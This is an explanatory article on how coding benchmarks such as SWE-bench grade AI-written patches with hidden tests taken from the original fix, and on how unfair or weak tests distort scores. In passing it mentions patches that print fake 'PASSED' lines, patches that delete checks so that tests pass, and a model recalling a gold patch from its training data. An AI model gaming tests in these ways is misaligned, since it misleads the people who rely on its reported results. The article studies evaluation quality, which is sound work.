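# Hidden tests taken from the original human fix: how well they grade AI-written code

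## How a merged fix becomes the hidden test for an AI

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Since 2023, many of the best-known benchmarks have used problems that human developers had already solved in real software. Researchers restore the code to its state before the fix and ask an AI to solve the problem again. They grade the result with hidden tests, which the developers wrote alongside their own fix and the AI never sees. The score is reliable only if correct solutions pass these tests, including ones that look nothing like the original fix, and incorrect solutions fail them.

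The procedure builds on how open-source developers work, mostly on the website GitHub. A repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes. An issue is a numbered ticket in which someone, often a user, reports a bug or asks for a feature. To resolve an issue, a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to the code with a page for discussing them. In code review, other developers on the project read the changes, ask for revisions and decide whether to merge the pull request, which makes its changes part of the project. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code on a chosen input and passes or fails depending on the result. Developers who fix a bug often add a test for it in the same pull request, and the benchmarks depend on this habit.

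### From pull request to task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) developed the method for turning merged fixes into hidden tests in *SWE-bench*. They downloaded 93,139 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects, including the web framework Django, the plotting library Matplotlib and the computer algebra system SymPy. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed at least one file with a word like "test" in its path, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. A script identified the resolved issues from phrases such as "fixes #24" in the title, description or commit messages. This left 11,407 candidates.

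They then cut each candidate in two. The changes to test files became the test patch, a patch being a proposed change to a project's code, written out as lines to add and lines to remove. All the other changes became the gold patch: the human fix that the project merged, which the benchmark uses as its reference solution. ("Gold" is a habit of speech in machine learning, where it marks whatever answer the researchers treat as correct.)

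Jimenez and colleagues next restored the repository to the version the developer's pull request was based on, installed it, added the test patch and ran the tests. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. Each test falls into one of four groups depending on its results in the two runs, and only two of those groups count in grading.

| On the old code | With the gold patch | Name | Use in grading |
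|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | fail-to-pass | evidence that a patch solves the issue |
| passes | passes | pass-to-pass | evidence that a patch has not damaged existing behaviour |
| fails | fails | fail-to-fail | none |
| passes | fails | pass-to-fail | none |

Jimenez and colleagues dropped candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or whose code would not install or run. They also tried to remove tasks whose new tests crashed on the old code because they called a function or class that the developer had created and named as part of the fix. They reasoned that such names are usually arbitrary and the issue seldom mentions them, so even a human developer might have no way to pass. They therefore knew, when building the first benchmark of this kind, that a test can require something the issue does not reveal, and they screened for one form of this problem.

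After this filtering, 2,294 tasks remained, about one for every forty pull requests. The median task has an issue text of 140 words and a codebase of about 400,000 lines. Its gold patch changes around fifteen lines, usually in a single function. The median task also has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so in a typical task a single test determines whether the AI has solved the problem.

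### What the AI sees and how the grading runs

The AI gets the old code and the text of the issue. Jimenez and colleagues left out anything people wrote after the pull request's first commit (saved change), since it could give the solution away. The AI does not see the gold patch, the discussion in the pull request, or the hidden tests, which are the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests together. It works on the code for as long as its operators allow, then submits a patch.

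Grading then needs no human:

1. The grading program restores the old code and installs it.
2. It adds the test patch from the original pull request.
3. It applies the AI's patch. If the patch does not fit onto the code, even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the task scores zero.
4. It runs the test files that the pull request changed, and no others.
5. It looks up the result of every fail-to-pass and every pass-to-pass test. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved.

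The resolve rate, which leaderboards report, is the share of tasks that a system resolves in this sense. It gives no partial credit. The current grading code, which SWE-bench's *Harness API* reproduces, labels a patch "partial" if it passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests and breaks nothing, but such a patch does not count as resolved.

The same code contains some defences against patches that fool the grader. A patch can print its own lines reading "PASSED", so the program also checks whether the test command ended in an error. If a patch causes the test runner to skip a fail-to-pass test, that test counts as a failure. These checks protect the record of which tests passed, but they don't show whether the tests check for the right behaviour.

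### A task where this works well

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a SymPy task as an example of a good one. The task concerns `kernS`, a function that turns text into a mathematical expression. SymPy normally multiplies a number into a bracket automatically, so that 2(x + y) becomes 2x + 2y, and `kernS` is meant to prevent this. It inserts a placeholder name into the text wherever a multiplication sign or a minus sign comes directly before a bracket, converts the text, and then removes the placeholder.

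A user gave the function the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and it crashed. The issue contains little more than this input and the error message, in which the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment". The cause can be worked out from the repaired function, which is reproduced in pyfemtet's *Source code for sympy.core.sympify*. No bracket in this formula directly follows a multiplication or minus sign, so the function did not create a placeholder name. The old code looked for the name anyway, while the repaired code looks for it only if it has created one.

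The pull request added one line to SymPy's tests:

`assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)`

The test gives `kernS` the text from the issue and checks that it returns the right expression. On the old code the call crashes and the test fails. With the gold patch the call returns the expression and the test passes, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. An AI that has never seen the gold patch might make the same repair, make the function return early when there is nothing to mark, or rewrite the function altogether. Any of these passes if the result is right and the older tests still pass. The developer who reviewed the task for OpenAI gave it the best possible mark for both the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the test, and noted that the test uses exactly the input from the issue.

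The fairness mark means that no correct solution should fail. Even here, though, an incorrect patch could pass the new test by stopping the crash for this one formula but not for others.

### Why researchers replay history

Before 2023 the standard coding benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems, most of which a programmer can solve in a few lines. Replayed tasks are much closer to a programmer's actual work, because they come from problems people had in codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines, and the AI has to find where to make the change.

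The tasks are also quick to grade. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* lists a time of 15 to 50 minutes for all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, on one ordinary machine. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves the same way on different computers, so two laboratories that grade the same patch should get the same result. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their scripts work on any Python repository on GitHub with little human effort, so researchers can keep collecting new tasks from after a model's training data ends.

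Replaying an issue that has already been fixed allows a system built in 2026 to be tested on the same task as one built in 2023. The alternative is to send the AI's patches to live projects and see whether the maintainers merge them. That would measure something closer to what people want to know, but it would take up the time of maintainers who did not volunteer for an experiment. It also could not be repeated on equal terms, because an issue stays open only until somebody fixes it.

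Most of the evidence on how well hidden tests grade code is about SWE-bench and two successors. SWE-bench, released in October 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from twelve Python repositories, built by the steps described above. The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them.

In August 2024, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had screened for unclear issues and unfair tests. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models, until OpenAI stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

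The newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 are held back by the company. Each task comes from a pair of consecutive commits instead of a pull request. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task description, along with the names of functions and classes where the tests rely on them.

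All three use the same rule for success. Every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test must pass.

### Where the weakness enters

In the original project, reviewers read the fix and decided whether it was good. The test only had to confirm that the change did what its author intended and catch later changes that broke it. The test's author knew the fix and could write the test to match it, down to details that the issue never mentions. The benchmark has no reviewers and grades code by the test alone, even though the test's author never saw that code and had no reason to anticipate it.

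The process of building the task does little to make up for this. The builders run the hidden tests on only two programs, to confirm that the old code fails and the gold patch passes. The basic recipe doesn't require them to try a second correct solution, or a wrong one that looks right. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that their procedure scores a patch "with respect to the behavior of the solution", meaning the gold patch. They also listed as one of the benchmark's merits that a model may produce a novel solution that departs from the original. These two claims are compatible only where the tests check what the issue asks for, as in the `kernS` case, and not where they check what the gold patch happened to do.

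Because a patch must pass all fifty-two tests, a single unfair test is enough to reject a correct patch, an error called a false rejection. A false acceptance happens when a patch is wrong in a part of the code that none of the tests exercises. Adding tests makes false acceptance less likely, but each new test might also require something the issue left open. False acceptances raise the resolve rate and false rejections lower it, so the raw rate alone doesn't show which error is larger.

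Later audits found many faulty tasks in these benchmarks, and the faults matter more as systems improve. When the best model resolved 2% of SWE-bench, nearly all failures were clearly the model's fault, and unfair tests had few correct patches to reject. By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI then had to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

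## What a test written for one fix can show

Perfect hidden tests would accept every patch that satisfies the issue, however it is written, and reject all others. In practice, the tests may reject some correct patches (false rejections) and accept some incorrect ones (false acceptances). These grading errors are separate from the mistakes a model makes in writing a patch.

The way a replayed task is built guarantees that the gold patch passes the hidden tests and the old code fails them, but it guarantees nothing about any other patch. There is good reason to think that the gold patch satisfies the issue, since the project merged it, although merged fixes sometimes contain bugs.

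A bug can have correct patches other than the developers' own. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 machine-generated patches that researchers judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in code from the developers' patches, and some changed a different part of the program.

### What the fail-to-pass check certifies

A fail-to-pass test, in the words of Wu and colleagues, "distinguishes those two program states", meaning the old code and the code with the gold patch. But the two programs usually differ in more than the bug, because the developer also had to choose details such as the wording of an error message or the order of a list. A test of any of these choices fails before the gold patch and passes after it, so it also counts as a fail-to-pass test.

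Suppose an issue reports that a function meant to list an article's tags always returns an empty list. The gold patch returns the tags in alphabetical order, and the test compares the result with an alphabetical list. A patch that returns the same tags in the article's order resolves the issue but fails the test. The test is overspecified, meaning it requires something the task description leaves open. Now suppose the test checks only that the list is not empty. The old code still fails and the gold patch still passes, but so does a patch that returns the wrong tags. This test has low coverage, meaning it checks too little of the requested behaviour. A single test can have both faults. If it checks only that the first tag is "animals", it may reject the patch that keeps the article's order and accept one that always returns "animals".

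Research on AI-written tests has found the same gap. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) points out that the fail-to-pass condition doesn't check whether a test rejects wrong fixes that look right. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) ran AI-written tests on large pools of other patches. One test that met the condition rejected about half of the correct patches for its task and accepted about a third of the incorrect ones. Here "correct" means only that a patch passed the original benchmark's hidden tests, so the figures measure how closely the AI-written test agrees with those tests. They still show that a test can meet the condition and sort other patches badly.

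### The test-oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever is used to judge whether a program's behaviour is right. For a replayed task, the hidden tests are the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed decades of work on how to obtain an oracle. Computers had become good at generating test inputs, but someone still had to know the right output for each one. Few projects have a full written specification, and when no other oracle is available, testers rely on a person who knows informally what the program should do.

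Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function that accepts some behaviours, rejects others and gives no verdict on the rest. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that is always right, which nobody can have except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. They say that an oracle cannot, in general, be both. When an oracle is applied to whole patches, accepting a wrong patch is a failure of soundness and rejecting a right one is a failure of completeness.

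Without a specification, testers derive an oracle from something else. They may treat the previous version of the program as correct wherever nobody intended a change. Pass-to-pass tests work much like this. Testers may also compare the program with a version that another team wrote independently, which is useful because separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake. Fail-to-pass tests usually lack this independence, because the developer who wrote the gold patch typically wrote the tests too. If that developer misread the issue, both the patch and the tests contain the mistake, and a patch that follows the issue correctly can fail.

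### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers in automated program repair encountered false acceptance years before SWE-bench. The field's early systems made many small changes to a faulty program and kept any version that passed the project's tests. Researchers call any patch that passes the tests "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the published patches of three such systems. Two had each reported fixing about half of a shared set of 105 defects, and the third had reported fixing all 24 it tried. Qi and colleagues first reran the patches on the tests the systems had used and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Then they read every plausible patch in context and made sure they had a test that exposed the fault in each incorrect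 one.

| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches were not even plausible, because the original test runs had barely checked the output. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. For PHP, the patched interpreter ran the script that decided whether the patch passed, so a broken patch could affect its own test result.

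Most of the plausible patches passed by removing functionality. In one libtiff defect, a check against integer overflow was coded incorrectly. The test suite included an input that wrongly triggered the check, but no input that should have triggered it. The systems could therefore pass the tests by deleting the check, which reopened an old security hole. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as each of the other systems.

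These proportions do not carry over to AI systems on replayed tasks, because GenProg and its relatives used the tests to steer their search, which is impossible when the tests are hidden. But a patch that disables a check can still pass hidden tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a case from SWE-bench Verified. SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user tried to create the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off, because the function for extracting the imaginary part returned something that Python treats as true even when the part was zero. The gold patch explicitly checks whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The patch from CodeStory, an AI tool, skips the check whenever evaluation is off. It passes the hidden tests, but with evaluation off, SymPy will now also accept a point that has an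 imaginary coordinate.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured the problem in a controlled experiment on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in a beginners' course. For each program, the instructor had written one test suite from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers produced another, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its other name, TrpAutoRepair) repaired programs using the instructor's suite, and the researchers then ran the results on the suite they had held back. Every repaired program passed all the tests its tool had been given, but the median one from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches did better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests.

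The origin of the tests mattered most. When Smith and colleagues swapped the suites and repaired programs with the tests made from the model solution, the patches did much worse on the instructor's tests. In one example, a function should return the median of three numbers. A student's version failed only when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. It failed one of the six tests made from the model solution, which checked the median of 2, 0 and 1. GenProg added a rule that returns the third number in nearly all cases where the second is smaller than the first. All six tests then passed, since no other test had a second number smaller than the first. But the patched function gives 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, while the student's version had passed six. In a replayed task, this patch would pass the one fail-to-pass test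 and all the pass-to-pass tests despite making the program worse.

The students' own final fixes also failed many of the held-out tests, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students never saw the instructor's tests. They learned only how many their code had passed, and could resubmit as often as they liked until the deadline. So people can also fit code to a test suite, even without seeing the tests. The instructor's versions of these programs were 13 to 24 lines long, and the effect may be larger or smaller in large projects.

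### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

The effect of both errors on a benchmark score follows from simple arithmetic. Let c be the share of a system's patches that are correct. Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of its correct patches that the tests fail, and a the false-acceptance rate, the share of its incorrect patches that the tests pass. Correct patches make up c of the total, and a fraction 1 − r of them pass. Incorrect patches make up 1 − c of the total, and a fraction a of them pass. The observed pass rate p is the sum:

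p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Fiedler (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The relationship holds for any grader that gives a yes or a no.

Suppose one system is correct on 90% of tasks and another on 70%, and that r is 0.10 and a is 0.20 for both. These values are illustrative, since measured rates vary with the benchmark and the method. The results on 100 tasks are as follows.

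| | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 90 | 70 |
| Correct patches that pass | 81 | 63 |
| Incorrect patches that pass | 2 | 6 |
| Observed pass rate | 83% | 69% |
| Wrong verdicts | 11 | 13 |

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14 in the test scores. The formula can be rewritten as p = a + c(1 − r − a), so each extra point of true performance adds only 1 − r − a points to the score, which is 0.7 here. Scores can therefore range only from 20%, for a system that is always wrong, to 90%, for one that is always right.

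The weaker system's score is only one point too low, even though 13 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, because the tests reject seven correct patches and accept six incorrect ones. These two kinds of error cancel exactly when c equals a/(r + a), which is two thirds in this example. The score is too low when c is above that level and too high when c is below it. An accurate total is still little help to anyone who needs the individual verdicts, for example to find out which tasks a system cannot solve.

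If r and a were known, the true rate c could be calculated from the observed rate p: c = (p − a)/(1 − r − a). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI graders, with r and a estimated from a sample of answers whose correctness has been determined separately. When 1 − r − a is small, a slight error in the estimate of r or a changes the corrected rate a lot.

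### When the order of systems can change

If r and a are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, the better system still gets the higher score. This is why people usually defend an imperfect benchmark by saying that its ranking is correct even though its scores may be inaccurate. That defence fails if the error rates differ between systems.

The value of r might differ because an overspecified test rejects correct patches that depart from the gold patch, so a system whose patches resemble the gold patch has fewer correct patches rejected. Wu and colleagues warn that a strict oracle can reward resemblance to a reference solution that the system was never shown. An exact copy of the gold patch passes by construction. *Decided or Open?* (2026) reports that language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and proposes using these copies as a ready-made check on the grading,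 because a failing copy usually means something is wrong with the test setup. However, the check cannot expose an overspecified test, because a copy of the gold patch meets even the test's arbitrary requirements.

Suppose one system solves 80% of tasks correctly but often does so differently from the gold patches, so the tests reject 15% of its correct patches. A second system solves 76% correctly and stays closer to the gold patches, so the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches. If the tests also pass 20% of each system's incorrect patches (a = 0.20), the first system scores 72% and the second 77%, which puts the worse system ahead by five points.

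The false-rejection rate can also differ because systems solve different tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined a set of training tasks of the same kind. It judged the tests liable to reject correct patches on 74% of the tasks that a model never solved and on 20% of those it sometimes solved. If a stronger system solved more tasks from the first group, such tests would therefore grade more of its correct patches. The false-acceptance rate may also differ, for instance if a stronger system makes subtler mistakes that fewer tests catch.

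Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, though with AI judges rather than tests. Two language models had answered biology questions, and the judges told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. If each of two scores may be off by five points in either direction, any gap of less than ten points could be reversed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied this allowance to three comparisons, and only the largest gap, about 17 points, was too wide to be reversed.

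### Why more tests need not mean truer verdicts

An obvious remedy for false acceptance is to add tests. A patch must pass every test, so if the patches stay fixed and the tests give the same result on every run, any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. Adding tests therefore cannot raise the pass rate or a, and it cannot lower r.

A lower score after adding tests is therefore not evidence that the grading has improved. In the example above, 63 correct and 6 incorrect patches from the weaker system pass. If new tests reject six more patches, the pass rate falls to 63% whichever six they are. But the number of wrong verdicts falls from 13 to 7 if those six are the incorrect ones, and rises to 19 if they are all correct. The verdicts become more accurate only if the new tests reject more incorrect patches than correct ones, which depends on whether the tests' expected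 results follow from the issue or merely from the gold patch.

To find out which has happened, someone has to examine the rejected patches. Wu and colleagues describe a case from automated program repair in which researchers ran generated tests on 257 patches that earlier work had labelled correct. The expected results came from the developers' fixed programs. The tests rejected 16 patches, and inspection showed that ten of these were wrong and six had been rejected by mistake.

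## Expert reviews of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The most direct way to find unfair tests is to have programmers read them. OpenAI organised two such reviews, one in 2024 to build SWE-bench Verified and another that led it to abandon that benchmark in February 2026. Reviewers judged whether a correct solution to each task could fail the hidden tests. Their results therefore show the share of tasks where the tests could reject a correct patch. How often this happens also depends on the patches being tested.

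### How the annotators worked in 2024

OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks chosen at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and candidates had to pass a test based on these before starting. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code. Three developers labelled each task independently. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SPICE* that the work took about 2,265 hours and cost more than $170,000.

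Following OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, each developer imagined having to resolve the issue without asking for clarification. They read the issue text but not the discussion beneath it or any page it linked to, because the AI would see neither. After rating the text, they studied the gold patch and the tests and rated whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Both scales ran from 0 to 3, and OpenAI treated 2 and 3 as severe.

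| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | All possible solutions pass |
| 1 | Some gaps, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, some unusual ones may not |
| 2 | Vague, with no clear picture of success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

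OpenAI told the annotators to look for problems in functions, variable names and error messages that the gold patch introduced and the issue does not mention.

The question about tests appeared under the heading "False Negatives", OpenAI's term for false rejections. Annotators could separately report other major problems, such as tests that are easy to cheat. But OpenAI did not directly ask them whether a wrong patch might pass, so the campaign screened for unfair tests much more thoroughly than for weak ones.

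The instructions use scikit-learn-14520 as an example of severe faults in both the issue and the tests. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had noticed that `TfidfVectorizer`, which turns texts into numbers, accepts a `copy` option that has no effect. The issue contains little more than links to the two places in the code and the question "Is there anything I am missing?" An engineer might respond by making the option work, removing it, or explaining that the behaviour is intended.

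The project's developers decided to phase the option out, so the hidden test requires a deprecation warning, a notice that a feature will be removed in a later version. The warning must also match the developers' exact wording, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". They chose this wording while discussing the pull request, which the AI cannot see. A patch that makes the option work will fail, and so will one that issues the right warning in other words.

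### One objection out of three

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels for each question. It discarded a task if the label for either question was 2 or higher, or if any annotator had reported another major problem. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall, which left about 540. It then chose 500 of these, including as many as possible of the tasks that would take more than an hour and selecting the rest at random.

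The 61.1% is much higher than the share of tasks a typical annotator objected to. If each annotator objected to the tests of 27% of tasks, independently of the others, the chance that none of the three objected to a given task would be 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73, or 39%, and the rule would flag the other 61%. All three would object to only 2% of tasks, or about 33.

The real annotators agreed more often than that. OpenAI published their individual labels, and *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) sorts them into severe and not severe. All three annotators found severe faults in the tests of 321 tasks, or 19%. They split on another 718, with one or two of the three objecting, so the average annotator must have objected to between 33% and 47% of the tasks.

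The three annotators disagreed on whether the issue text had severe faults in 589 tasks, and all three found such faults in only 61, less than 4%. So for most of the tasks that OpenAI counted as underspecified, at least one annotator considered the issue text clear enough.

Oliva and colleagues measured how much the annotators agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found 0.41 for the tests. For the issue texts, they report 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. Values below about two thirds are usually considered poor. Combined with the vote counts, an alpha of 0.41 implies that the average annotator objected to the tests in about 39% of tasks. A majority vote would then have flagged roughly 38% of tasks, instead of 61%.

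Oliva and colleagues also found low agreement when they applied OpenAI's instructions to 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers with at least three years of professional experience, and they met every week to discuss disagreements. Alpha still stayed below 0.67 in all seven weeks, and for the tests it ranged from about zero to 0.39. Oliva and colleagues concluded that test adequacy is inherently subjective. Their results suggest that knowledge of the project also matters. Agreement on the tests was highest in a week with many tasks from a project the annotators had already discussed in depth, and lowest when they turned to one they did not know well.

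Discarding a task whenever one annotator objects removes many acceptable tasks and still misses faults that all three annotators overlook. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes how two researchers rechecked the unanimous labels and dropped 148 tasks from the set used to study test quality, mainly because the tests expect an exact error message that the issue does not contain. That is up to 22% of the roughly 660 tasks whose tests all three annotators had accepted. Yet the annotators did object in django-15869, where the test also expects the exact text of a warning, so they evidently did not apply the instructions consistently across tasks.

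The 2024 figures therefore give a wide range for the share of SWE-bench tasks with unfair tests. All three annotators judged the tests unfair in 19% of tasks, and at least one did in 61%. Some of the tasks that no annotator objected to have the same kind of fault.

### What the screening did to scores

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o resolved 16% of SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. OpenAI took the higher score on Verified as confirmation that the original benchmark had underestimated models.

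Part of the rise could have come from Verified having a larger share of easy tasks. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for 77.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with more than 90% of those in Verified. OpenAI therefore compared scores among tasks with similar time estimates, averaging over several scaffolds. These scores also rose, most clearly in the two shortest time categories, which a change in the mix of tasks alone would not have caused.

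This check supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. If an issue was too vague to solve, annotators could estimate the time as though someone had already clarified it. Two tasks with the same estimate could therefore differ greatly in how hard it was to work out what the user wanted. Because the screening removed the vaguer tasks, some of the improvement may come from clearer issue descriptions rather than fairer tests.

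The two scores also allow a rough estimate of how many discarded tasks GPT-4o resolved. About 32% of the tasks survived the screening. If GPT-4o resolved a third of those, they account for 10.5 points of its original 16. The other 5.5 points must have come from the discarded 68%, so it resolved about 8% of them. The discarded tasks were therefore much harder to pass, but not all impossible, which fits OpenAI's own description of the screening as "likely to be overzealous".

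### Estimates of what the screening missed

In June 2025 the research group Epoch AI published *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), which estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were still faulty. Brand and Denain took the five best submissions on the leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They read 40 of these, looking for unclear issues and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. If it also held for tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure would be 10%.

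Brand and Denain judged tasks strictly to find an upper limit on the error rate. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. Many engineers would fix both without being told to. With a more lenient standard, Brand and Denain would have put the error rate nearer to 5%.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs per task. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported and confirmed faults in 82 of the 138 tasks.

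| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Narrow" tests, which enforce details of the implementation | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| "Wide" tests, which check functionality the issue does not mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI uses two labels for overspecified tests. A narrow test accepts only a small range of solutions, and a wide test covers more behaviour than the issue asks for. Both kinds reject correct patches. Neither label means that a test is too weak to catch wrong patches.

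### A function name nobody mentioned

The audit's example of a narrow test is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, a variable `a` has the hint `str`, for text, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

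The developer who fixed this issue wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. If the function does not exist, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. An AI that reads the type hints correctly but puts the code in an existing function, or gives its helper another name, therefore fails every test without having its diagrams checked.

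Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tests of this kind when they built SWE-bench, and OpenAI explicitly warned the 2024 annotators about them in its instructions. A single severe label would have kept the task out of Verified, so none of the three annotators can have given it one.

### One issue, tests for three

SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` takes a, n and p and looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. In the issue for sympy-18199, a user reports that the function misses the solution x = 0 whenever a is divisible by p. In the user's example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. Both a and 0⁵ leave no remainder when divided by 17, so x = 0 is a solution, but the function does not return it.

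The pull request that fixed the missing zero also fixed two other issues with the same function and extended it to values of p that are not prime. The benchmark's task description contains only the missing-zero issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

The tests here are sound, since they check useful behaviour that the developers intended, and the task would be fair if the description included the other two issues. One could therefore blame the description as easily as the tests, and OpenAI was not consistent about this. It wrote in its summary that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct submissions, but in its detailed account it attributed the same 59.4% to faults in the tests, the description or both. For the 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, the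 distinction makes little difference to grading, since correct patches can fail either way. But OpenAI did not explain the remaining seven, so it clearly identified overspecified tests in 54.3% of the audited tasks.

### From 138 tasks to the whole benchmark

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, a news report on the audit, incorrectly states that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. That figure applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were the ones that gave o3 trouble. Unfair tests can make a model fail, so flaws should be more common among those tasks than among the 362 that o3 solved reliably.

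If the reviewers were right about the 82 faulty tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. A model can consistently pass an overspecified test if its usual choice matches the developer's. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used AI models to screen all 500 tasks for overspecified tests and flagged 117.

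OpenAI's 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's 5% to 10%, mostly because OpenAI's reviewers judged 59% of the tasks they read faulty, while Brand and Denain judged 35% faulty. At the lower rate, about 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would have been faulty, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Task selection does not explain the gap between the two rates, because Brand and Denain read only tasks that all five leading submissions had failed, and one would expect faults to be at least as common among those.

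The number of readers probably explains part of it. With six or more engineers on each task, someone is more likely to think of a reasonable solution that the tests would reject. The additional team could remove false alarms, but it looked only at faults somebody had reported. OpenAI did not publish how often the engineers agreed. Given how much the 2024 annotators disagreed, the 16.4% depends a good deal on where the reviewers drew the line between a detail a competent engineer should infer and one nobody could know.

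### Remembering the fix

OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible, or 6.2% of the 500-task benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu note that a system that passes an overspecified test must have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the rest of the code or recalled it from training. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, and models train on public code, so the training data may have included the gold patch, the tests and the discussion around them.

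In one case, OpenAI could see the recall in the model's reasoning. The tests for django-14725 require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The issue does not explicitly ask for it, and an engineer working from the issue and the old code alone would have had no reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", meaning versions of Django. It noted that the code it was given was a development version of 4.1, concluded that the parameter might not exist yet, and decided to add it. OpenAI traced this knowledge to Django's release notes.

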